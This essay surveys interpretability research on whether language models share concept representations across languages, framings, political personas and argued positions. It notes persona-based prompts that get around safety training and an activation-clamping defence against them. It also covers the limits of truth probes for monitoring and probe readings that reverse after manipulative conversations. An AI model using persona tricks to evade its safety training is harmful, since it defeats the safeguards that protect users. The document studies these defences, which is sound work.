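Wu and colleagues also compared sums in digits with sums in words. "5+3" and "two plus six" have the same value, though they are not translations of each other, and their activations were more similar than those of sums with different values. This resembles the disagreement about interest more closely than translation does, because "agio" and "reward for parting with liquidity" are different descriptions of the same £5. However, recognising that the two phrases are about the same payment takes some economics, not just the ability to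 add.

To test whether the model uses such a representation, the researchers used English number words to push it from "three" towards "two" while the model was completing equations such as "4=1+". With strong enough steering, the model wrote "2+1" instead of "3" in more than 90 per cent of cases, so it had compensated for the smaller number. In another test, the English words "start" and "end" changed how Llama 2 completed a Python command in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases.

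Similarity between activations can come from shared words rather than shared meaning. Wu and colleagues controlled for this with 2,233 sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", each paired with a logical formula stating who did what to whom. They then swapped the two names in the formula, which reverses the roles without changing the words used. In most of the models, the sentence's activation was closer to that of the correct formula than to that of the swapped one, though the oldest model, BLOOM, did little better than chance. A study of schools of economics would need a similar control.

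### Which parts of a circuit are shared

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, to stand in for part of the model. This let them trace how the second network's 30 million features influence one another and the answer.

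The prompts in all three languages activated features for smallness and for opposites, which led to features for largeness. Other features kept track of the language and determined whether the answer was "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Lindsey and colleagues changed these three components separately:

- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
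- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer and nothing else.

The features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength to make that swap work.

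Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers chose these groups because they were multilingual, so this number doesn't show how many of the model's features are. Only 10 of the 27 were important enough to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three languages, so a feature can be active in every language without contributing equally to every answer.

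A broader test used paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. For each pair of languages, Lindsey and colleagues counted the features active in both versions and divided by the number active in either. The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and highest in the middle. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still had a special status, because the shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English answer than to the answers in other languages.

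The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. In the "small" example, it also missed an important step, where the features for opposites seem to change what the model attends to. The swaps are more reliable evidence because they changed the original model's answers.

### The same task in another format

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B series of examples of antonyms, such as "big" and "small", and of categories, such as "table" and "furniture". They presented each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

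For each attention head, the researchers measured how similar its output was for every pair of prompts. They scored each head by how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept and a 0 for every other pair. They then summed the outputs of the three best heads to get a concept vector. In the 70B model, vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Some agreement is to be expected, because the researchers chose the heads that best grouped prompts by concept.

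Opiełka and colleagues used steering as a more independent test. They mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, so that either an antonym or a translation could come next. Adding the concept vector for antonyms made an antonym more likely, and the vector from French prompts worked as well as the one from English prompts. The vector from multiple-choice questions had almost no effect, although its cosine similarity to the English one was 0.7. So even if the directions for the concept of interest in Austrian and Keynesian texts had a similarity of 0.7, steering with one might fail on texts from the other school.

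With concept vectors and no examples in the prompt, the 70B model answered correctly only 2 per cent of the time. With function vectors, an older kind that sums the outputs of the heads with the most effect on the answer, it did so 58 per cent of the time. But function vectors grouped multiple-choice prompts together regardless of the concept. The heads that most affect an answer can therefore differ from those that represent the concept independently of format. A researcher who looked for only one kind of head could reach the wrong conclusion about whether a concept is shared.

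No head in the model scored above 0.16 for grouping prompts by the concepts "previous" and "next", compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal concepts. The prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and rows of letters or words in which the model had to name the item just before or after a marker. The model answered 98 per cent of the list questions correctly and 62 per cent of the marker questions, so it could do the tasks without a common linear representation. In letter puzzles that depend on alphabetical order, its accuracy fell from 35 per cent with the normal alphabet to zero when many letters were out of order.

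Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could represent "next" in a non-linear way that their method misses. Even so, the result is a warning for research on interest. The model may not have a single direction for "next", even though people use that one word in all these tasks and the model succeeds at most of them.

A shared representation might also take time to form. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a puzzle about stacking blocks in which the actions have unrelated names. As the models reasoned, their representations of each action moved towards the average representation of that action across many different names. The change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. If a model likewise needs several paragraphs to work out what "agio" refers to, the word's first mention in a passage might be a poor place to look for a concept that the schools share.

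### Five framings of a thousand words

A framing changes the emphasis placed on a concept, but not necessarily the claims made about it. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) investigated whether a framing shifts the representation of every concept in the same way. They used 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions.

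The neutral prompt for a word such as "interest" would be "Thinking of the following concept: interest." Five other prompts directed attention to the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. In each prompt, the word came at the end, just before the full stop, so that its activation could reflect the framing. The researchers recorded this activation, r, for about 1,000 words, and subtracted the neutral version from the framed one:

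φ(word, framing) = r(word, framing) - r(word, neutral).

They called this difference the displacement. In the earlier decomposition, the subtraction removes the concept part and leaves the change in the viewpoint part (here, the framing) plus the change in the interaction. If the separation is additive, the interaction is zero, so a given framing should displace "interest", "carpet" and every other word by the same vector.

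The displacements differed considerably. Hu, Niu and Varma scaled them to the same length and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation, so they concluded that no single vector describes the effect of a framing.

But this figure doesn't measure how much of the displacement is common to all words, because principal component analysis first subtracts the average displacement. Suppose a framing moves each of twenty words two units in the same direction. It also moves each word one unit along one of ten other dimensions, with two words moving in opposite directions along each. The squared length of each displacement is 4 + 1 = 5, so the common shift accounts for 80 per cent of it. Subtracting the average removes that shift and leaves equal variation along the other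 ten dimensions, so the first component explains only 10 per cent of the remaining variance.

They also calculated the average squared angle between each word's displacement and the central direction for that framing, which captures the common shift better. It was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Random directions would give about 2.47, or 90 degrees. If every word were at the typical angle, the common direction would account for about 42 to 63 per cent of each displacement's squared length, and the rest would be specific to the word.

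Framings therefore seem to have a large effect that is common to all words and another large effect that varies by word. A single vector captures much of the effect of a framing, though Hu, Niu and Varma are right that it also misses a good deal. Some of the common effect may come from the wording, because the neutral prompt has a colon before the word and the others have "of", "by", "about" or "involving". Each framing has only one prompt, so its effect can't be separated from that of its wording. Repeating the experiment with paraphrases of each prompt would help.

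Words rated as more abstract in a standard set of human concreteness ratings tended to have displacements further from the common direction. The correlations between concreteness and this deviation ranged from -0.21 to -0.41 across four models and three depths. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move a shorter distance relative to the length of their neutral activation, with correlations between -0.22 and -0.32. These correlations are modest, so a word's concreteness only weakly predicts how a particular framing will move it.

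Another test showed that the pattern is partly shared between models. If a framing moved "interest" in Qwen2.5-7B much as it moved "profit" and "rent", the researchers would predict its effect on "interest" in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging the displacements of other words in Llama, giving the most weight to words such as "profit" and "rent". They predicted a fifth of the words from the other four fifths. The predictions were clearly better than those made with randomly shuffled weights, both for how far a word moved and for how its direction differed from the average.

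These findings make it unlikely that a concept's representation under a given framing is exactly the sum of a concept vector and a framing vector. If schools of economics behaved similarly, adding a "Keynesian" vector averaged over many concepts would move the representation of interest only part of the way from its Austrian position to its Keynesian one. The error might be larger for interest, which is fairly abstract, than for a more tangible concept such as a banknote. A researcher could probably reduce it by using the shifts of related concepts, such as profit and rent, as in the test between models.

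There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to interest. First, abstract words often have several meanings. The prompt about feelings might lead a model to read "interest" as curiosity, while the one about general knowledge might suggest bank loans. Part of the displacement would then come from a change of meaning, which a passage about loans would prevent. Second, the five framings don't contradict one another. A person can think about the feelings credit evokes and about its category without changing their theory of credit.

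### Agreement between models

The transfer of displacements from one model to another is related to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that different neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, because they are all learning about the same world. If so, a finding about how one model represents interest might apply to others.

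Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested part of this idea in small networks trained on the answers to geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates. Networks trained on different kinds of question arranged the same cities quite differently. Those trained on several kinds had representations more similar to one another, even if they had no kind of question in common. By analogy, a model that learns from many schools might form a more general representation of the concept of interest than one that learns from a single school. But all of Park's questions were consistent with one map, while the schools give incompatible accounts of some things.

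In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) question how much such similarity means. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science and other fields to 16 models, and measured whether problems with similar activations in one model also had similar activations in another. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Untrained models with random weights resembled one another more than trained models did (0.864 compared with 0.612), so a high score can come from the models' shared architecture.

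Usama and Chang conclude that models process their input similarly but reason differently. The low score in later layers is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because those layers prepare the next token and the models divide text into different tokens. Usama and Chang also found that a probe for correct answers was 66 per cent accurate when transferred between models, only about 3 points better than always giving the more common label. Removing the information the probe used changed 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers, though, as with any such removal, the same information may have remained along other directions.

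Agreement between models doesn't show whether each model represents a concept in the same way across rival schools. Two models could score 1 if both represent Austrian and Keynesian interest separately but arrange those representations in the same way. Two others could each have one shared representation and score much lower because they differ in other respects. Researchers therefore have to compare the schools within each model first.

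### Translation and disagreement

The evidence from languages shows that a model can represent a concept while other components vary independently. So if a model had separate representations of interest for each school, the reason would not be that such networks can't share one representation across schools. But translation and a change of school differ in how they affect what the model has to predict.

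After "the rate of interest rises when", a French text and its English translation continue with the same statement, so a model can work out the continuation once, in its middle layers, and choose the words later. A Keynesian text, however, might continue with a greater wish to hold cash, and an Austrian text with a greater preference for present goods. Because the school affects which ideas come next as well as how they are worded, combining the concept with the school in the middle layers would be more useful than combining it with the language there.

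Tests that change the school of thought are also harder to score than tests that change the language. When Dumas and colleagues changed the language of "lemon", there was a short list of correct answers. If a researcher changes the school in a passage about interest, someone has to judge whether a whole paragraph consistently gives the Keynesian explanation.

Translations could nevertheless provide a baseline. Böhm-Bawerk wrote in German and Keynes in English, and each author's books exist in the other's language. A researcher could measure the distance between the activations for a passage and its translation, and compare it with the distance between the activations for the two authors' explanations of interest in the same language. If the second distance were no larger than the first in the middle layers, the model would be representing a change of theory much like a change of wording.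 A larger distance would be harder to interpret, because the two authors' passages would differ in more than their theory of interest.

Patching would be a stronger test. A researcher could average the activations for "interest" over all the schools and insert the result in place of "wages" in a Keynesian discussion of wages, from an early layer onwards. If the model then gave a coherent Keynesian account of interest, that would be evidence that the schools' representations share a part, as it was for "book", but only if the prompt did not already contain enough about interest for the model to give that account without the inserted activations.

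## How a political persona changes the relations among concepts

A model might place "interest" near different concepts depending on which school it is speaking for. *Persona Perspectives*, by Austin Kozlowski, Avital Mintz and Madison Lee of the University of Chicago, tests this with American liberals and conservatives rather than economists. The method comes from sociology, where researchers had already compared groups by training a small model on each group's texts.

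### Separate embeddings for separate texts

A word embedding is a list of numbers that a small network learns for a word from the words that tend to surround it. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, unlike its activation in a large language model. Words with similar surroundings get similar lists, so "doctor" and "lawyer" end up close together if both often appear near "job", even if they never appear in the same text.

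In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) used word embeddings to measure cultural associations. To find a gender direction, they subtracted "woman" from "man", "she" from "he" and so on, then averaged the differences. A word's cosine similarity with this direction shows how masculine or feminine its typical contexts are. As a check, they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, such as steak, on a scale from very feminine to very masculine. The ratings correlated at 0.88 with the words' positions along the gender direction in an embedding trained on Google News. The correlation was weaker for social class (0.40 to 0.60, depending on the embedding) and ranged from 0.17 to 0.70 for race.

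An embedding reflects the texts it was trained on, so Kozlowski and colleagues trained one for each decade of American books in the twentieth century, and others on British and American books from around 1900. They described each embedding as a social space seen from a given vantage point. One could also train separate embeddings on Austrian and Keynesian books, but then each school would have its own representation by design. A large language model learns from all the schools at once, and the question is whether it can reproduce each school's relations among concepts when it speaks for that school.

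### Semantic axes inside a language model

*The Geometry of Culture* built its directions from pairs of opposites. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applied this method to the lists that language models look up before their first layer. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, then applied it to activations deeper in the network. They gave Llama and Qwen models prompts such as "Tell me about piano" and averaged the activations to get one vector per word. From these they built semantic axes:

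axis = (1/10) Σ (positive word - negative word),

where the sum runs over ten pairs of opposites. The pairs for the good-bad axis include "good" and "bad", and "great" and "terrible".

Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the positions of 360 words on 32 axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In the two Llama models, the correlations for individual axes ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The angles between the axes also matched the survey. For example, if people who rated a word as beautiful also tended to rate it as soft, the two axes usually had a positive cosine. Three directions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation among the axes in the smaller Llama model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one. If all the axes had been at right angles, three directions would have accounted for about 9 per cent.

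These angles affect what a model says. When the researchers steered a word along one axis, the model also changed its rating of the word on other axes, and the change was larger for axes with a higher cosine with the first. They call these changes spillovers. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft. The researchers did not give the model a persona in any of these experiments.

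### Four instructions and 33 axes

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee repeated the measurements with an instruction before each prompt, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they also ran the model with no instruction and with "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". Most of the results are for Llama 3.1 8B, but they repeated the analyses on seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

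Under each instruction, the researchers put each of 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as "What does 'piano' mean to you?" They then averaged the last-token activations over the five prompts. The main results come from layer 24 of 32. They also rebuilt 33 semantic axes under each instruction, so the representations of the words and the axes could both change.

If a persona only added the same vector to every activation, rebuilding the axes would cancel that vector. Suppose "liberal" is at (1, 0), "conservative" at (-1, 0), "good" at (0, 1) and "bad" at (0, -1). Each axis is the difference between its two words, so the liberal-conservative axis is (2, 0), the good-bad axis is (0, 2), and their cosine is 0. Adding (5, 3) to all four words changes neither difference, so the cosine stays at 0. But if the persona first moves "liberal" to (1, 1) and "conservative" to (-1,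 -1), and then adds (5, 3) to all four words, the liberal-conservative axis becomes (2, 2) and the cosine rises to 0.71.

A change in the cosine between two axes therefore means that the persona moves some words differently from others, which is an interaction between concept and viewpoint in the earlier decomposition. Rotating the whole space or stretching it equally in all directions could not cause this change either, because both preserve angles.

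### What changes and what stays the same

Without an instruction, a word's position on the liberal-conservative axis had almost no relation to its position on the good-bad axis, with a correlation of 0.02 across the 9,493 words. The instruction to be a helpful assistant raised the correlation only to 0.21. Under the liberal persona, words closer to the liberal end tended to be closer to the good end, with a correlation of 0.75, while under the conservative persona this was true of words closer to the conservative end, with a correlation of 0.79.

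The angles between the axes changed in the same way. The table shows some of the largest changes in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Cosine between | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "liberal" and "us" | 0.52 | -0.48 |
| "liberal" and "good" | 0.39 | -0.47 |
| "collective" and "successful" | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| "hard" and "good" | -0.02 | 0.29 |
| "hard" and "strong" | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| "hard" and "conservative" | 0.08 | 0.39 |

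The liberal-conservative axis changed by far the most. This is the least surprising result, because people who take a side usually think well of it. It is also weak evidence about whether the two sides have different concepts. An economist could become a Keynesian, come to regard Keynesians as wise, and still have the same idea of what a loan is. The wording of the instructions may also contribute to the change, because they contain the words "liberal" or "conservative", which the researchers also used to build this axis. Researchers could measure the effect of the repeated words by describing a persona only by its opinions, without a party label.

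The changes involving "hard" and "collective" are more informative, since neither word appears in the instructions. They also agree with studies of American voters, cited by Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, that trace the political divide to equality versus individualism and to an emphasis on strictness versus care. Gender associations changed too. Under the liberal persona, "feminine" was weakly aligned with "us" (0.19), and under the conservative persona, "masculine" was weakly aligned with "strong" (0.18) and "good" (0.11).

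Most of the geometry was similar under both personas. "Lawyer" remained close to "attorney", and the kind-cruel axis remained close to the good-bad axis. The 33 axes form 528 pairs, and a pair's cosine differed by 0.099 on average between the two personas. But the cosines of the liberal-conservative axis with the axes for "us", "good", "successful", "strong" and "wise" differed by 0.76 to 1.00. These five pairs are about 1 per cent of the pairs but account for about 8 per cent of the total change.

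The size of the effect also depends on where one reads the activations. Averaging over all the tokens after the instruction, instead of using only the last one, reduced the average difference from 0.099 to 0.048. The pattern was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of differences. At the last token the model is about to answer, so its activation may partly represent what a conservative would say about "hard", as well as the word itself. The differences were also absent in the earliest layers and appeared by about halfway through the network, where the model could have already combined the word with the persona to prepare an answer.

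### Agreement with other models and with partisan texts

Switching between the liberal and conservative personas changed the relations among concepts in similar ways across models. The researchers subtracted each model's 528 cosines under the conservative persona from those under the liberal one, then correlated these differences between models. Three quarters of the way through the network, the correlation averaged 0.84 over the 28 pairs of models. Because it compares only the differences between personas, it isn't inflated by all models placing "good" near "kind".

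For a second comparison, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee returned to the method of *The Geometry of Culture*. They trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, political podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens on each side. They built the same 33 axes in both embeddings and subtracted one set of cosines from the other. These differences correlated with the differences between personas at 0.64 on average, and at 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B. The embeddings had no persona instructions, so their differences come from how the two sides write.

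The researchers tentatively suggest that a persona instruction makes a model form a space of concepts like the one it would have learned from that side's texts alone. A correlation of 0.64 means that the two sets of differences share about 41 per cent of their variation, so the resemblance is considerable but far from complete.

The party labels may account for much of the match. The liberal-conservative axis is in 32 of the 528 pairs, and a few very large differences can dominate a correlation. Campaign emails praise their own side and attack the other, so the embeddings probably have the same large differences for this axis. Repeating the calculation with the other 496 pairs would show how well the subtler changes agree. The researchers also chose the embedding settings after comparing several, without preregistering them, which could make the match look somewhat better than it would on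 new texts.

### Side effects under each persona

If the changed angles affect the model's behavior, they should change the side effects of steering. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee asked the model whether it associated a word more with one term or its opposite, such as "good" or "bad". While it answered, they steered it along a different axis, such as soft-hard. They did this for every ordered pair of different axes, 1,056 in all, and averaged the effects over 1,000 words.

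The side effects under each persona were best predicted by that persona's own angles:

| Angles used for the prediction | Correlation under the liberal persona | Correlation under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona's | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The opposite persona's angles still predicted the side effects fairly well, as expected if most of the geometry is shared. Where two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along the first also had a larger effect on the second under the liberal persona. The correlation between the two differences was 0.69.

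This is evidence that the changed relations affect the model's answers, but the test is less strict than Kozlowski and Boutyline's earlier one. They steered only at the tokens of the word under discussion, so the effect had to pass through the model's representation of that word. The persona experiment steered at the last token of the prompt, which directly produces the answer. For this reason, the researchers left out each axis's effect on its own rating, but steering along an axis that had tilted towards "good" could still push the model directly towards answering "good".

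They also appear to have steered each persona with its own version of the axes. Adding the same soft-hard vector under both personas would remove this difference. If the side effects still diverged, the divergence would have to come from how the model responded to the vector.

### Truth and morality probes trained without a persona

Each of these cosines compares two axes from the same persona, so they can't show whether the two personas use the same directions. In the earlier example with four coordinates, two schools had identical distances between concepts but shared no direction. A probe trained without a persona and then applied under both personas can test whether they share directions.

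Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee trained such probes for truth and morality. For truth, GPT-5-mini wrote 4,596 pairs of statements based on Wikipedia articles that had been screened to exclude politically controversial subjects. Each pair had a true statement and a slightly altered, false version of it. For example, one pair describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film and as a romantic comedy. For morality, they used 4,000 pairs of actions, such as honestly telling a supervisor that one is sick and lying about being sick.

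The researchers built three kinds of probe. The first was an ordinary linear probe on all 4,096 numbers. The second used only eight features from a sparse autoencoder. The third used the vectors of hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "incorrect", to reduce the risk that the probe would learn an unrelated difference between true and false statements.

Without a persona, the truth probes were 94 to 99 per cent accurate on new uncontroversial statements, and the morality probes were about 99 per cent accurate on new actions. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder probe for truth dropped from 97 to 88 per cent under the conservative persona. The other probes transferred well, which means that the personas share directions for truth and morality, at least on subjects that liberals and conservatives don't dispute.

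The same probes gave different readings on disputed subjects. The researchers tested 360 factual claims, on topics such as climate change and election fraud, and 300 actions, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. They expected liberals to endorse half of each set and conservatives to endorse the other half.

- For liberal factual claims, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86 per cent without a persona and 98 per cent under the liberal one. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50 per cent for all three probes.
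- For conservative factual claims, all three probes gave lower probabilities under the liberal persona than under the conservative one. Many of the claims still counted as false under the conservative persona.
- For conservative moral positions, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 per cent under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67 and 97 per cent under the conservative one.

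Switching from the liberal to the conservative persona lowered probe scores for liberal claims and raised them for conservative ones. A persona that added the same vector to every activation could not produce this pattern, because it would move a probe's score in the same direction for all statements.

The results in the other seven models were broadly similar, although the researchers could test only the linear and hand-built probes in those models. One statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction from what was expected, for the linear truth probe on conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B.

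It is less clear what the probes detect. Almost any speaker would accept a true statement on an uncontroversial subject, so a probe trained on such statements can't distinguish truth from what the current speaker would accept. Its readings on disputed claims fit what the speaker would accept better than they fit truth. They also match the model's answers. Even with a conservative Republican persona, Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied climate change, and the probes also classified many conservative factual claims as false under that persona. If the probes detect what the speaker would accept, their direction has the same meaning under every persona, and the persona changes where a disputed claim lies along it.

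In economics, a similar case would be a model that uses the same direction for high and low interest rates whether it speaks as an Austrian or a Keynesian, but places "people have become more patient" at different points along it depending on the persona.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, also predicted which side would endorse each claim, and the researchers treated these predictions as hypotheses rather than facts. Random errors in the predictions would make the two personas look more alike. A separate problem is that GPT-5-mini and Llama may have learned the same stereotype of a Republican. The results therefore concern how models portray the two sides, and actual voters may differ.

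All the political instructions told the model to speak as a member of a side, and none told it to describe that side's views. If a truth probe's readings change only when the model adopts a side, the probe would remain usable for monitoring neutral summaries but not role play.

### A persona as a direction

Other researchers treat a persona as a direction they can add to a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) that introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. Developers can use these vectors to monitor or steer a model's character, and to detect when further training has changed it.

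Lu and colleagues extended this approach to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each of three models gave 1,200 responses by answering the same 240 questions under five instructions. The researchers discarded the responses that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest. The direction along which the roles varied most was nearly the same in all three models. Analysts and reviewers were at one end, close to the models' normal behaviour, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the model's normal behaviour minus the average for all the roles.

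Steering along this axis changed how fully a model took on a role. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. The researchers also found a way to keep models near their normal behaviour:

h ← h - v · min(⟨h, v⟩ - τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along that axis. If the position is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. Applying the formula in several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training, without lowering the model's scores on four tests of ability.

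A single direction can thus have large effects, but the method takes the mean over hundreds of questions, so it finds what a role adds on average. *PersonaManifold* (2026) replaces the straight line with a curved surface on which about 2,000 personas are points, but each point is still an average over 40 questions, minus the activation for a neutral prompt. Averages like these capture the viewpoint part b_v. The semantic axes in *Persona Perspectives* do not, because they are differences between words under the same persona, so b_v cancels out and only the concept part and the interaction remain.

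Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured both parts together, though for task instructions rather than personas. In one experiment, they asked models about the topic of 1,920 short stories and then about the emotion in the same stories. They looked for a rule that would convert the activations for the first question into those for the second, and tested it on stories they hadn't used to find it. The simplest rule adds one vector to every activation. More flexible rules also rotate the space, stretch it along some directions, or mix its coordinates freely:

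new activation = b + (x - a)M,

where x is the old activation, a and b are fixed vectors and M is a matrix.

Across six models and six sets of texts or images, adding one vector explained the largest share of the change. But it didn't change the distances between stories, so it couldn't group them by emotion. Mixing the coordinates was the first step that came close to reproducing that grouping. Adding the vector alone changed the models' answers substantially, and the more flexible rules brought them closer to the answers under the second instruction.

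If personas work like these instructions, the direction accounts for most of the change in activations, and the reorganization for a smaller part that affects how concepts relate. Hu, Niu and Varma take a similar view of framings.

So the two accounts conflict only if we assume that a persona is just an added direction. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee reject that assumption, and their results contradict it. Lu and colleagues don't defend it either. They say it is probably wrong to assume that the assistant persona is a linear direction, and suggest that the model may represent some of the persona non-linearly.

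The persona direction may cause the reorganization. Adding a vector to every activation in one layer changes what later layers compute, and those layers could then move "hard" closer to "good". A researcher could test this by adding a conservative persona vector in an early layer, with no instruction in the prompt, and rebuilding the semantic axes in layer 24. If the angles changed as they did with the instruction, the vector alone would be enough to produce the conservative arrangement of concepts. If the angles stayed as they were without a persona, the model would need the instruction itself to rearrange the concepts.

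## Whether readings of truth and ethics change with the side the model argues

Schools of economics differ partly in the claims they accept. Keynesians accept that interest is the reward for parting with liquidity, and Austrians do not. A model that can argue for both schools might keep a fixed assessment of each claim, even when it argues for a school that disagrees with that assessment, or it might represent a claim as true whenever the school it is arguing for accepts it. Truth and morality probes gave different readings for disputed claims under liberal and conservative personas, but the model kept one persona throughout each prompt. A conversation in which the model changes sides is a stricter test.

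### A search for knowledge that found an opinion

The problem first came up when researchers tried to find out what a model knows without telling the probe which statements are true. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that a probe gives the two texts, CCS looks for the probe that minimizes

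(p⁺ - (1 - p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

summed over all the questions. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Burns and colleagues thought that few properties other than truth would fit this pattern, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can fit it. For example, a probe could give 1 and 0 for every question that mentions cats, and 0 and 1 for every other question, and both terms would be zero whatever the right answers are. A Keynesian's opinions would fit the formula as well as the truth does, because someone who accepts a claim also rejects its negation.

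The proof doesn't show that CCS finds such properties in practice, so the researchers tested CCS on film reviews. After each review they added a randomly chosen sentence saying either that Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then accurately predicted Alice's opinion, but not whether the review was actually positive.

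Another experiment conveyed Alice's opinion only through examples. She classified texts correctly except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answer.

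Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe in the film experiment may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. But they also thought that models probably represent the beliefs of different political groups and cultures, because this helps to predict text. If they are right, an unsupervised search for what a model knows about interest could instead find what one school believes about it.

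### A factuality direction and opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and used yes-or-no questions about basic science (such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and about the model itself. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of the questions to distinguish factual from non-factual answers, and kept the rest for testing. Because they supplied both answers, they could also get a reading for the one the model would not have given.

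They summarized the readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) - φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's reading before it is converted to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer reads 3 and the other reads -2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both readings by 4, the question still adds 5. A general shift towards "Yes" doesn't change the margin either, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half the questions. A conversation can therefore make the margin negative only by changing the readings of particular answers relative to each other. In the earlier decomposition, this would be an interaction between the claim and the context.

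The researchers first trained the probe only on questions with no earlier conversation. They then tested it after a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two absurd answers, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The factual and non-factual answers swapped positions along the probe's direction, and a probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, so the directions could simply have represented whichever answer the situation called for.

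To control for this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the factual questions to the training set and labelled the answers by their actual truth, so the new probe had to work whether or not the model was supposed to answer falsely. They used this probe for their later main experiments. They didn't fit an ethics direction this way, so their evidence that ethical readings reverse comes only from opposite day, and the instruction to answer wrongly could explain the reversal.

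### Conversations that reverse the reading

The researchers then gave Gemma two existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, from a published study, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. At several points in each conversation, they added a question and an answer and read the probe.

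The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations. The margin for questions on the topic of conversation became negative, so the answers the researchers labelled factual had the lower readings. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
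|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
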